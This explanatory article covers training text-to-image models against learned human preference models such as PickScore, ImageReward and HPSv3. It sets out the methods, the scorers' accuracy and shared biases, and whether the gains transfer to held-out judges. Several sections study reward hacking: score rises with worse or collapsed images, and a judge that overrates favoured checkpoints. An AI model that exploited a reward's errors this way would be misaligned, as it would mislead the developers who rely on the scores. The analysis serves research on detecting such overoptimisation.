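# Human preference models as rewards for text-to-image models, and whether the gains transfer to unseen preference models

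## What is a preference model, and how is an image generator trained against one?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates an image from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are well-known examples. A preference model is a separate network that scores these images. Engineers train it on many thousands of human choices between images made for the same prompt. Given any prompt and image, the trained network returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the result. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are commonly used preference models.

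Developers can use a preference model to rank finished images, and also to train an image generator. They take a text-to-image model that has been through its ordinary training (the base model) and adjust its weights so that its images score higher. This fine-tuning usually raises the score, but the images don't necessarily get better, because the score is only an estimate of what people like. Fine-tuning favours any images the preference model rates highly, including ones it overrates.

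### How noise becomes an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. They are trained on real images with captions. A fixed procedure mixes random noise into each image, in amounts ranging from slight to so much that only noise is left, and the network learns to remove the noise using the caption as a guide. To generate a new image, a program starts with pure random noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some noise each time, until a clean image remains.

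The arithmetic is easiest to see in rectified flow, the variant behind many recent models. Let $y_0$ be a real image, $\epsilon$ an image of pure noise and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. The noisy image lies on the straight line between them:

$$y_t = (1-t)\,y_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network takes $y_t$, $t$ and the prompt $x$ as input and learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon - y_0$, the direction of travel along that line. For example, if a pixel has value 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise, then halfway along, at $t = 0.5$, its value is 0.2 and its velocity is −1.2. Going back half a unit of time gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original value. When the model generates a new picture, there is no original value to recover. Many images are compatible with the same noise, so the network can only predict an average velocity over them. The sampler therefore takes small steps and computes a new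 prediction after each.

Training of this kind approximates maximum likelihood, so the model learns to produce images about as often as they occur in the training data. But those images are mostly not what users would choose. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) points to training images with odd viewpoints and objects cut off by the frame, where users usually want the subject whole and centred. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists wrong object counts and distorted or duplicated limbs among the results, and attributes them to a noisy training distribution that differs from the prompts users type. Fitting the data more closely does not reliably help, since *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) notes that changes which make the objective follow likelihood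 more strictly often make the images look worse.

### From choices to scores

Preference models get around this by learning from people's choices directly. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $y_w$ for the image the annotator chose, $y_l$ for the one the annotator rejected, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. Each image has a strength $e^{r(x,y)}$, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

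$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The second form follows from dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_w)}$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a probability. Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product over all pairs into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so the loss for one pair is

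$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward with this loss. Their annotators ranked several images per prompt, and a ranking of $k$ images yields up to $k(k-1)/2$ pairs.

Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle against a blue door", and the network gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. The loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the annotator chose A and $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if the annotator chose B, and the higher loss leads to a larger correction to the weights.

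The loss depends only on the difference between the two images' scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a score has no natural zero, and the raw scores of two preference models are not comparable. For example, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) reports an average PickScore of 22.34 and an average ImageReward of 0.87 for the same base model on the same prompts. The loss also contains no information about why the annotator chose A, so colour, composition and fidelity to the prompt are all combined in a single score.

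### The fine-tuning objective

Let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the distribution of images that the model under training produces for a prompt, and $p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ that of the base model. The standard objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score, and the second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over images from the fine-tuned model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the fine-tuned model produces images that the base model would rarely make. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, justify the penalty on the grounds that a model trained on the reward alone may overfit to it and lose skill it had at the start.

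The objective has a known optimum,

$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the two bicycle images again and suppose the base model produces them equally often. At the optimum A outnumbers B by a factor of $e^{0.8/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.4$ that is about 7; with $\beta = 0.1$ it is nearly 3,000. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use this ratio to locate the danger. Where the preference model has two images in the wrong order, the same formula makes the worse one more common, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the mistake.

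The penalty is infeasible to compute directly because the probability of a finished image is a sum over every noisy path that could lead to it. Fan and colleagues proved that the divergences at the individual denoising steps add up to at least the divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images, and they penalise that sum instead. Each step is a Gaussian, so its divergence has a simple formula. In a flow model, it is a multiple of the squared distance between the two models' velocity predictions.

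### Training routes

The training methods differ mainly in what they need from the reward. Backpropagation needs the reward's gradient, which is how the score would change with each pixel. Policy gradients and DiffusionNFT need only the score, and direct preference optimisation uses preference pairs instead of a score.

Policy-gradient methods treat denoising as a series of decisions. At each step the state is the prompt and the current noisy image, the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next, and the reward arrives once, at the end. Black and colleagues call their version DDPO. Its sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so each step is a random draw whose probability is exactly computable even though the finished image's is not. With $T$ steps counted down to the finished image $y_0$, the gradient is

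$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{t-1}\,|\,y_t, x)\Big]$$

The method generates an image, scores it, and makes each step that led to it more probable in proportion to the score. The reward is only a multiplier, so any function that returns a number can be used. Black and colleagues trained on the size of the compressed image file, for example. They left overoptimisation to future work. DPOK, which Fan and colleagues developed independently at about the same time, uses the same kind of gradient with ImageReward as the reward and adds the KL penalty.

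Flow models posed a difficulty for this approach, because their usual sampler is deterministic: the same starting noise always gives the same image, and there are no alternative steps to compare. Liu and colleagues solved it in Flow-GRPO by replacing the sampler's ordinary differential equation with a stochastic one. The new equation injects noise at every step yet leaves the overall distribution of images at each moment unchanged. For every prompt the model then generates a group of $G$ images, and each image's advantage is its score relative to the group:

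$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r(x,y_i) - \mathrm{mean}\{r(x,y_1),\dots,r(x,y_G)\}}{\mathrm{std}\{r(x,y_1),\dots,r(x,y_G)\}}$$

Four images with scores 21, 22, 22 and 23 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The advantage replaces the raw reward in the gradient, a clipping rule limits the size of each update, and the KL penalty stays. Liu and colleagues generate training images in 10 steps instead of the 40 used by the finished model, which made training more than four times faster. Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, scores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.02 give exactly the same advantages as the first set, so a difference that no person would notice can change the model as much as a large one. Much new work still starts from the group-relative form, including *AdaGRPO* (2026) and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026).

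Preference models are neural networks, so software can compute how a score depends on each pixel and, by working back through the denoising steps, on the generator's weights. ReFL, the method in Xu and colleagues' paper, stops denoising at a random late step (between the 30th and 40th of 40), predicts the clean image from there, scores that prediction and backpropagates through the one step. Xu and colleagues chose this range after tracking ImageReward's scores during denoising. Good outcomes began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but good and bad outcomes could generally be told apart by score only from about step 30. They add the original denoising loss to stabilise training and use no KL term. DRaFT, the method in Clark, Vicol and colleagues' *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), runs the sampler to the end and backpropagates through all the steps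 or only the last $K$. It raised an aesthetics predictor's score more than 200 times faster than DDPO did. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, backpropagates through a random number of steps. Storing every intermediate result would take about a terabyte of graphics memory, but they reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training small add-on weight matrices and recomputing intermediate results when needed.

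These groups disagree about how far back the gradient should go. Xu and colleagues found that training on the last denoising step alone was unstable and gave bad results, while Clark and colleagues found that it gave the most reward for the computation used. Prabhudesai and colleagues object that backpropagating through only the last few steps may change an image's fine detail but not its content. But gradients also make it easy to raise the reward in unintended ways. When Prabhudesai's group backpropagated through the whole chain every time, the model collapsed within two passes through the training data and produced the same image regardless of the prompt.

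Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate preference model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents it as a way round the instability of the multi-stage procedure. The derivation starts from the optimum above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the $Z(x)$ terms, since both images share a prompt. The resulting loss applies directly to the generator, which acts as its own implicit preference model. For diffusion models, the probabilities are again intractable. Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, instead minimizes an upper bound on the loss derived from Jensen's inequality, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. In practice, a program adds noise to both images of a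 pair and compares how well the trained model and the base model remove it. The loss falls when the trained model improves on the base model more for the chosen image than for the rejected one. It depends only on that difference, so it can also fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images. A preference model can label the pairs instead of a person, but its errors then affect training through the labels.

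DiffusionNFT also avoids both likelihoods and reward gradients. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, generate a group of images for each prompt, score them, and convert each score into a number $q$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image that is average for its group. They then add noise to the finished images and train with the ordinary velocity loss, split into two branches:

$$L = q\,\|v^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-q)\,\|v^{-} - v\|^2$$

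Here $v$ is the true velocity for the noised image, $v^{+}$ is a blend of the predictions of the old model and the one being trained, and $v^{-}$ is the reflection of $v^{+}$ about the old model's prediction. Training therefore makes the model more likely to reproduce high-scoring images and less likely to reproduce low-scoring ones. Training on the high-scoring images alone led to collapse. The method uses only the final images, so any sampler can produce them. On GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks counts, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting accuracy was low because the model ran without classifier-free guidance, a common sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt.

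### Reward hacking and the missing true reward

All of these routes can raise a score without improving the pictures. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward overoptimisation: the training reward goes up while the quality it stands for goes down. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formal definition. Let $R$ be the true reward, $r$ the proxy that training uses, and $J(p,R)$ the average true reward of a model $p$. The proxy must first correlate with $R$ on the outputs of the base model. Reward hacking then occurs when a model optimised for $r$ satisfies

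$$J(p_\theta, R) < J(p_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

so that the developer would have done better to leave the base model alone. The correlation requirement excludes silly cases. Someone who maximised $-R$ would certainly lower the true reward, but $-R$ was never a plausible proxy. He and colleagues apply the same inequality to image generators.

The formal test counts fewer cases as reward hacking than everyday usage does. A model that improves and then loses only part of the gain is still better than the base model, so it has not hacked its reward under the inequality. Most people who train image generators would say it had. An average over single images can also miss a loss of variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, measured image quality held up, but different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures in one style. They count that as reward hacking, and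 Clark and colleagues classify a similar collapse the same way.

A larger problem is that nobody can compute $J(p,R)$. For images, $R$ would be what people think of every picture the model might produce for every prompt. A panel of raters gives only a sample of those opinions, from particular people answering a particular question. Xu and colleagues call human evaluation the touchstone, but they built ImageReward partly because such evaluation costs too much to scale. So researchers substitute another model for $R$. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the truth and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the small model without a KL penalty cut the large model's score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a well-chosen penalty raised it to 16.81. They did not train on the large model because it is also a proxy, and enough optimisation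 could hack it too.

Image researchers also use preference models left out of training to detect differences that don't show up in the training reward. Liu and colleagues trained a model on a rule-based reward, the GenEval checks, both with and without the KL penalty. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% in both cases. On a separate set of general prompts, however, the score from ImageReward, a preference model not used in training, rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the penalty and fell to 0.44 without it.

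How much a score tells us depends on how the evaluator was used. The training reward is the score, or mixture of scores, that fine-tuning raises, so an increase in it shows only that the optimiser works. A selection judge is the evaluator that developers use to choose which saved version of the model, or checkpoint, to report. Picking the best of twenty checkpoints by ImageReward favours those that ImageReward overrates, even if ImageReward supplied no gradient during training. A held-out judge is an evaluator that was not used in the training, in its safeguards or in the choice of checkpoint. GARDO, for example, uses ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor to decide which images receive the KL penalty, so neither is a held-out judge for models trained that way. If a model was trained against PickScore, testing it on new prompts does not make PickScore a held-out judge.

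Transfer is a rise in a held-out preference model's score that results from training on a different reward. The transfer gap is the difference between the gain on the training reward and the gain on the held-out model, measured in comparable units. If fine-tuning on PickScore also raises ImageReward and HPSv2 scores, the images may really be better, or the training may have exploited a weakness that the preference models share. The open questions are therefore how much of the gain on one preference model appears in others that were not used in training, and whether people also see an improvement.

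## Which preference models are in use, and how far do they agree?

A second preference model is a useful check on the first only if the two could disagree. How easily they can disagree depends on the pretrained network each started from (its backbone), whose choices its developers collected, and what those people judged. The table describes eight models in common use.

| Preference model | Backbone | Human judgements | The annotators' task | Prompt seen? |
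|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP-L | Ratings of single photographs and generated images | Rate how good the image looks | No |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs from hired annotators | Rate prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank 4 to 9 images | Yes |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 583,747 training pairs from 4,375 web-app users | Choose between two images for one's own prompt, or call a tie | Yes |
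| HPSv2 | CLIP-H | 798,090 choices from a team of 57 | Rank images, with looks before prompt match in a conflict | Yes |
| MPS | CLIP | 918,315 choices from annotators | Judge aesthetics, prompt match, detail and the image overall | Only the relevant words |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | About 1.5 million pairs, new and old | Choose on looks, prompt match and coherence | Yes |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL-8B | About 212,000 new pairs, on top of HPSv3's | Pick the best and worst of six, once for prompt match and once for looks | Yes |
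| UnifiedReward | A pretrained vision-language model | About 236,000 samples from existing datasets, some of them video | Varies with the source dataset | Yes |

### Backbones and annotators

CLIP, the most common backbone in the table, is a pair of encoders trained to match web images with their captions. One encoder turns the prompt $x$ into a vector, the other turns the image $y$ into a vector, and the score is their inner product times a learned constant $T$:

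$$s(x,y) = T\; E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)$$

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) produced PickScore by retraining CLIP's encoders to give a higher score to the image a user chose. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) produced HPSv2 in the same way, with the same size of CLIP, the same number of training steps (4,000) and almost the same learning rate. Both papers write the loss as a KL divergence between the recorded choice and the predicted one, which *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows is the Bradley–Terry loss in another form.

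A CLIP model processes the prompt and the image separately and combines them only in the final dot product. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why PickScore mainly captures visual appeal and is weaker on the details of a prompt. ImageReward's backbone, BLIP, combines image and text features through cross-attention, so parts of the image can interact with particular words before a small network computes the score. HPSv3 and HPSv3++ use vision-language models from the Qwen-VL family, which process the image and the prompt together, and add a small network that outputs a score.

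Unlike the other models, the LAION aesthetic predictor scores images without the prompt, so it doesn't penalise an attractive image for showing the wrong subject. Kirstain and colleagues describe it as built on CLIP-L, and Wu and colleagues report that it was trained on absolute ratings of photographs from AVA and generated images from Simulacra. Ma and colleagues found that it strongly favoured oil paintings, and retrained it on 20,000 images of their own before using it to select photographs for their dataset.

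The people who labeled the data did quite different tasks. PickScore's labels come from users who typed their own prompts into a web app and repeatedly chose between two images. Kirstain and colleagues argue that these users knew what they wanted, whereas a hired annotator has to guess. Collecting labels this way gives researchers less control over the data. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training dataset, use a prompt that recurs more than 50 times, though Kirstain and colleagues give frequent prompts less weight in training.

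Wu's own annotators followed written rules to choose a clean, attractive image over a blurred or distorted one, even when the distorted one fits the prompt better. In one example, the prompt describes a cat with two horns on its head, and annotators should prefer a tidy picture with elf ears instead of horns to a badly distorted alternative. The HPSv3 instructions also tell annotators not to judge by prompt match alone. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduces MPS, which keeps such considerations separate by scoring each of four dimensions on its own and masking out the prompt words irrelevant to that dimension. UnifiedReward mixes them, because *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) pools existing datasets that cover both generation and understanding of images and video.

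HPSv3 has the most careful labels of the group. Between 9 and 19 people judged each new pair, and training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence. The model also outputs two numbers per image, a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both spreads:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \iint \sigma(r_1 - r_2)\; \mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1, s_1)\; \mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2, s_2)\; dr_1\, dr_2$$

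A large spread in the scores moves the predicted preference probability towards one half, so training can treat a pair of images as uncertain without making their mean scores similar. Modelling the spread raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test set and from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test set.

### Accuracy on one another's data

Ma and colleagues tested the scorers on four sets of human choices. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the scorer gave the higher score to the image people chose. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the training datasets for HPSv2 and HPSv3, and HPS is the first model in that series. An asterisk means at least some of the scorer's training data came from the same dataset as the test.

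| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, no preference training | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1* | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5* | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS | 66.7 | 61.2 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3* | 65.3 |
| MPS | 63.1 | 67.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8* | 66.8* | 85.4* | 76.9* |

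PickScore loses about nine points when it moves from its own test set to ImageReward's. ImageReward does only slightly better on Pick-a-Pic than a CLIP model with no preference training at all. (For PickScore on ImageReward's test set, Wu and colleagues report 62.9%, a little higher than Ma's figure.)

Random guessing scores 50% when every pair has a winner. But Pick-a-Pic includes ties, and Kirstain and colleagues award half a point when either the label or the prediction is a tie, which raises the score for random guessing to 56.8%. Five of the figures in the Pick-a-Pic column match theirs exactly, so the higher baseline should apply at least to those. Against that baseline, the LAION predictor is no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic, and ImageReward is about four points above chance rather than the eleven implied by a 50% baseline.

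People also disagree with one another. Xu and colleagues measured 65.3% agreement between pairs of annotators and 71.2% between pairs of researchers on their team. Wu and colleagues found 78.1% agreement between two people on HPDv2. When Kirstain's group asked friends and colleagues to predict what the app's users had chosen, they scored 68.0%, below PickScore's 70.5%. The group calls PickScore's result superhuman, but adds that the friends and colleagues did not know what the users had in mind.

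A model can predict people's preferences more often than two people agree with each other, because it can learn the majority view. Suppose that for every pair of images, 77.5% of people prefer the same one. Two people picked at random then agree 65% of the time ($0.775^2 + 0.225^2$), but a model that always picks the majority's choice is right 77.5% of the time. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 31% of the pairs and opinion splits evenly on the rest. Two people again agree about 65% of the time, but no model can do better than that. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether scores of 65% to 67% on ImageReward's test set are close to the best possible or could still rise by ten points.

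The high scores on HPDv2 also call for caution. The LAION predictor reaches 76.8% there without seeing the prompts, almost as high as the agreement between two people. Annotators evidently judged most of these pairs on looks, consistent with the rules they were given. Many of the pairs are also easy because they set a strong generator against a weak one. Two people agree 93.1% of the time when they compare Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, and HPSv2 gets 98.8% of those pairs right. Between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, human agreement falls to 65.2% and HPSv2's accuracy to 72.0%. Methods such as Flow-GRPO compare images from the same generator, so the accuracy that matters during training is probably closer to 72.0%.

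HPDv3 contains images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, as well as high-quality photographs. Every scorer is less accurate on HPDv3 than on HPDv2, and PickScore loses 14 points. Human disagreement doesn't explain the drop, because Ma and colleagues found that, by their measure, annotators agreed more on HPDv3 (76.5%) than on HPDv2 (59.9%). Wu's group reported a far higher figure for HPDv2, so the two groups must have measured agreement differently.

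Ma's group helped separate the effect of the backbone from that of the labels by training the HPSv3 architecture on Pick-a-Pic alone. It scored 70.6%, 61.0%, 80.2% and 64.9% on the four tests, in the order of the table. PickScore, which has a CLIP backbone and the same source of labels, scores 70.5%, 61.6%, 79.8% and 65.6%, so the newer backbone made almost no difference. The backbone did matter with more data. On the full training mixture, a CLIP model reached 63.5% on HPDv3 and Qwen2-VL-7B reached 76.9%. Scorers with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes, so these results don't prove that the two Pick-a-Pic models are interchangeable. But a held-out judge with a new backbone and old labels may provide less independent evidence than it appears to.

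In three tests that ranked whole generators instead of single images, each group's own scorer again came first. In Xu's test of six generators, ImageReward reproduced the human ranking perfectly. Kirstain's group compared 45 combinations of generator and settings, and the correlation with users' ratings was 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.79 for PickScore. In Ma's test, on mostly newer generators, the rank correlations were 0.77 for ImageReward, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.94 for HPSv3.

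### Agreement with people in an outside test

A comparison is more credible when the researchers did not build any of the scorers being compared. In one such study, *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) collected ratings from more than 40 AI researchers on pairs of images from 14 open generators. They compared these ratings with those of fine-tuned scorers and VLM judges, which are general vision-language models given both images and asked to rate them. Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings move together. Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

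| Judge | Correlation with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.498 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.461 | 0.176 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.407 | 0.140 |
| HPSv2 | 0.398 | 0.133 |
| ImageReward | 0.398 | 0.128 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.362 | 0.071 |
| VQAScore | 0.356 | 0.110 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.286 | 0.063 |
| Pixtral | 0.140 | 0.045 |

Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the best of these judges align well with people overall. That seems generous, since a correlation of 0.498 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. They also compared their researchers' ratings with those of college students on part of the data. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 depending on the quality being rated, so even the lowest kappa between people was nearly twice that of the best judge. Only one person rated each pair, which adds noise and lowers every number in the table.

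The judges also seem to form their ratings differently from people. People's overall ratings were strongly linked to their ratings of every specific quality except whether the requested objects were present. Claude's overall ratings, however, were closely linked to object presence, and GPT-4o's ratings of the specific qualities were barely related to one another.

These VLM judges date from 2024, and newer ones are much stronger, at least on narrow questions. Ban and colleagues split 100 users' prompts into 1,810 yes-or-no questions about what the image should contain, and had a person answer them for one generated image per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash matched the person's answers 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. These figures don't carry over to overall preference, because checking whether a sign is red is a more definite task than saying which picture people would like.

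### Scoring stronger and fine-tuned generators

*HPSv3++* (2026) addresses the problem that generators improve while a preference model stays fixed. Its examples show HPSv3 giving high scores to poor or off-topic images and underrating good ones from stronger generators. A related problem is that as fine-tuning makes a generator's images more alike, HPSv3's scores for images from the same prompt move closer together. In one run, their standard deviation fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

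The remedy starts with new labels for images from Qwen-Image, a strong recent generator. It produced six images for each of about 185,000 prompts, and annotators picked the best and worst of the six, separately for prompt match and for looks. All six images come from one generator, as they do in reinforcement learning. An automatic filter then dropped every pair on which both HPSv3 and a large vision-language model disagreed with the annotator. This removes careless labels, but it also removes pairs that the annotator judged correctly and both models got wrong, which are the most useful examples for training a corrected model. The test set went through the same filter, so accuracy on it may be inflated.

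Training has two stages. The first fine-tunes a version of HPSv3 on the new labels while protecting what it learned from HPDv3. At each step the software computes the gradient $a$ on new data and the gradient $b$ on old data. If their inner product is positive, the new gradient goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the software removes the part that conflicts:

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\, b$$

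For example, if $a = (1, -1)$ and $b = (0, 2)$, the inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is $(1, 0)$. It is at right angles to $b$, the gradient on the old data, so a small step along it leaves the loss on that data roughly unchanged.

The second stage adjusts the final layers that compute the score to suit the generator's capability and the progress of reinforcement learning. A small encoder estimates the capability from the images, and the user supplies a number for the progress. This stage reuses the new labels for looks and adds unlabelled images from generators of different strengths and from successive checkpoints. On the unlabelled images, training spreads out the scores within each group, up to a limit. The reasoning is that scores spread more widely on familiar kinds of images. After the first stage, the average spread had risen from 2.79 to 5.63 on Qwen-Image pictures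 but had hardly changed on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which were already familiar.

A preference model whose scores are more widely spread does not necessarily judge images better. Flow-GRPO rescales each group's scores, so a wider spread helps there only if the order of the images or the relative size of the gaps between their scores also improves.

HPSv3++ is more accurate than HPSv3 on the newer tests. It predicts 86.7% of choices on HPDv3, nearly ten points more than HPSv3, and 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, up from 70.8%. The whole gain on HPDv3 came from the second stage, since accuracy was still 76.5% after the first. On the older tests, HPSv3++ is slightly less accurate than HPSv3, at 66.0% on ImageReward's test and 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic's.

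HPSv3++ has a good but mixed record as a training reward. After 500 steps of training FLUX.1-dev, accuracy on GenEval had fallen from 0.870 to 0.825 with HPSv3 as the reward and risen to 0.903 with HPSv3++. But CLIPScore, which measures prompt match using a CLIP model without preference training, fell more with HPSv3++ (from 0.271 to 0.246) than with HPSv3 (to 0.263). On 100 prompts, twelve people compared Qwen-Image models trained on the two rewards and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The comparison did not include the unmodified Qwen-Image, so it doesn't show whether either fine-tuned model beats the original. *HPSv3++* also reports that both rewards become more prone to hacking under aggressive training settings, and that the visible difference between them shrinks under milder ones.

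### Shared ancestry

HPSv3's training set includes the older datasets. Of its 1.52 million pairs, 350,000 come from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPDv2 and 120,000 from ImageReward, or 47% in total. The rest are 652,000 new comparisons and 150,000 choices by users of the image generator Midjourney. HPSv3's high accuracy on the older test sets is therefore not evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar annotators. HPSv3++ is even closer to its predecessor. It starts from an HPSv3 checkpoint, uses HPDv3 as its reference data, and uses labels that HPSv3 helped to filter.

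These links matter when one model supplies the reward and another evaluates the results. If PickScore is the training reward, HPSv3 formally counts as held out, but nearly a quarter of its labels come from the same web app as PickScore's. HPSv2 has separate labels but began as the same kind of CLIP model. ImageReward shares neither its backbone nor its annotators with PickScore, so it is the cleanest check of the three. ImageReward and HPSv2 are less independent of each other than their backbones suggest, because most of HPDv2's prompts come from DiffusionDB, a collection of user prompts that Xu's group also used. The LAION predictor is also linked to the generators, because Stability's developers and their collaborators used it to clean Stable Diffusion's training data.

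Preference models with separate origins can still share biases. Ban and colleagues attribute a common bias towards aesthetics to PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward-2.0, a later version of UnifiedReward, although these models differ in backbone and supervision. Some of that bias probably comes from people. Ban's group took its prompts from a public leaderboard where users vote for whichever image they prefer. The generator Recraft V4 ranks only 29th there, but it came fourth of eleven on the group's checklist of each prompt's requirements, ahead of several systems that voters rank well above it. A preference model trained on entirely new labels could learn the same bias from the people who supplied them.

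## Do other judges also prefer the fine-tuned images?

When researchers fine-tune a generator on one preference model and score its images with another, the second score usually rises at first, though by much less than if they had trained on it directly. With enough training, the second score can stop rising and then fall, sometimes below where it started. Most studies report a single finished checkpoint, so they don't show this change, but a few track the scores during training.

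### New prompts and new judges

Clark and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on unfamiliar prompts and with an unfamiliar judge. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT, their gradient method, and scored each model with HPSv2 on the HPSv2 benchmark of animation, concept art, paintings and photos. For some models, they used HPSv2 as the training reward with prompts from HPDv2, the dataset behind that benchmark. For others, they used HPSv2 with prompts from Pick-a-Pic, or used PickScore as the reward. The table gives the average HPSv2 score for two versions of the method. DRaFT-1 sends the gradient through only the last denoising step, and DRaFT-LV averages the gradient over several re-noised copies of each image.

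| Training reward | Training prompts | DRaFT-1 | DRaFT-LV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.2695 | 0.2695 |
| HPSv2 | HPDv2 | 0.3467 | 0.3536 |
| HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | 0.3332 | 0.3349 |
| PickScore | HPDv2 | 0.2875 | 0.2870 |

Clark and colleagues conclude that their models transfer well across prompt sets and "fairly well across reward functions". The numbers are further apart than that wording suggests. Let $\bar J_r$ be the average score on judge $J$ for a model trained on reward $r$, $\bar J_J$ the average for a model trained on $J$ itself, and $\bar J_{\text{ref}}$ the average for the base model. The share of the direct gain that training on $r$ achieves is

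$$\text{share} = \frac{\bar J_r - \bar J_{\text{ref}}}{\bar J_J - \bar J_{\text{ref}}}$$

With PickScore as the reward, this is 0.0180/0.0772, or 23%, for DRaFT-1 and 21% for DRaFT-LV. The same calculation for the change of prompts gives 83% and 78%. Every number in the formula is an HPSv2 score, so the calculation doesn't require converting between the scales of two preference models.

The share is an imperfect measure because some of the direct gain in its denominator is reward hacking. Clark and colleagues describe their samples from HPSv2 and PickScore training as overfit, with less variety and less photorealism. A share of 100% would therefore be worrying, since it would suggest that training on PickScore exploits HPSv2's errors as fully as training on HPSv2 does.

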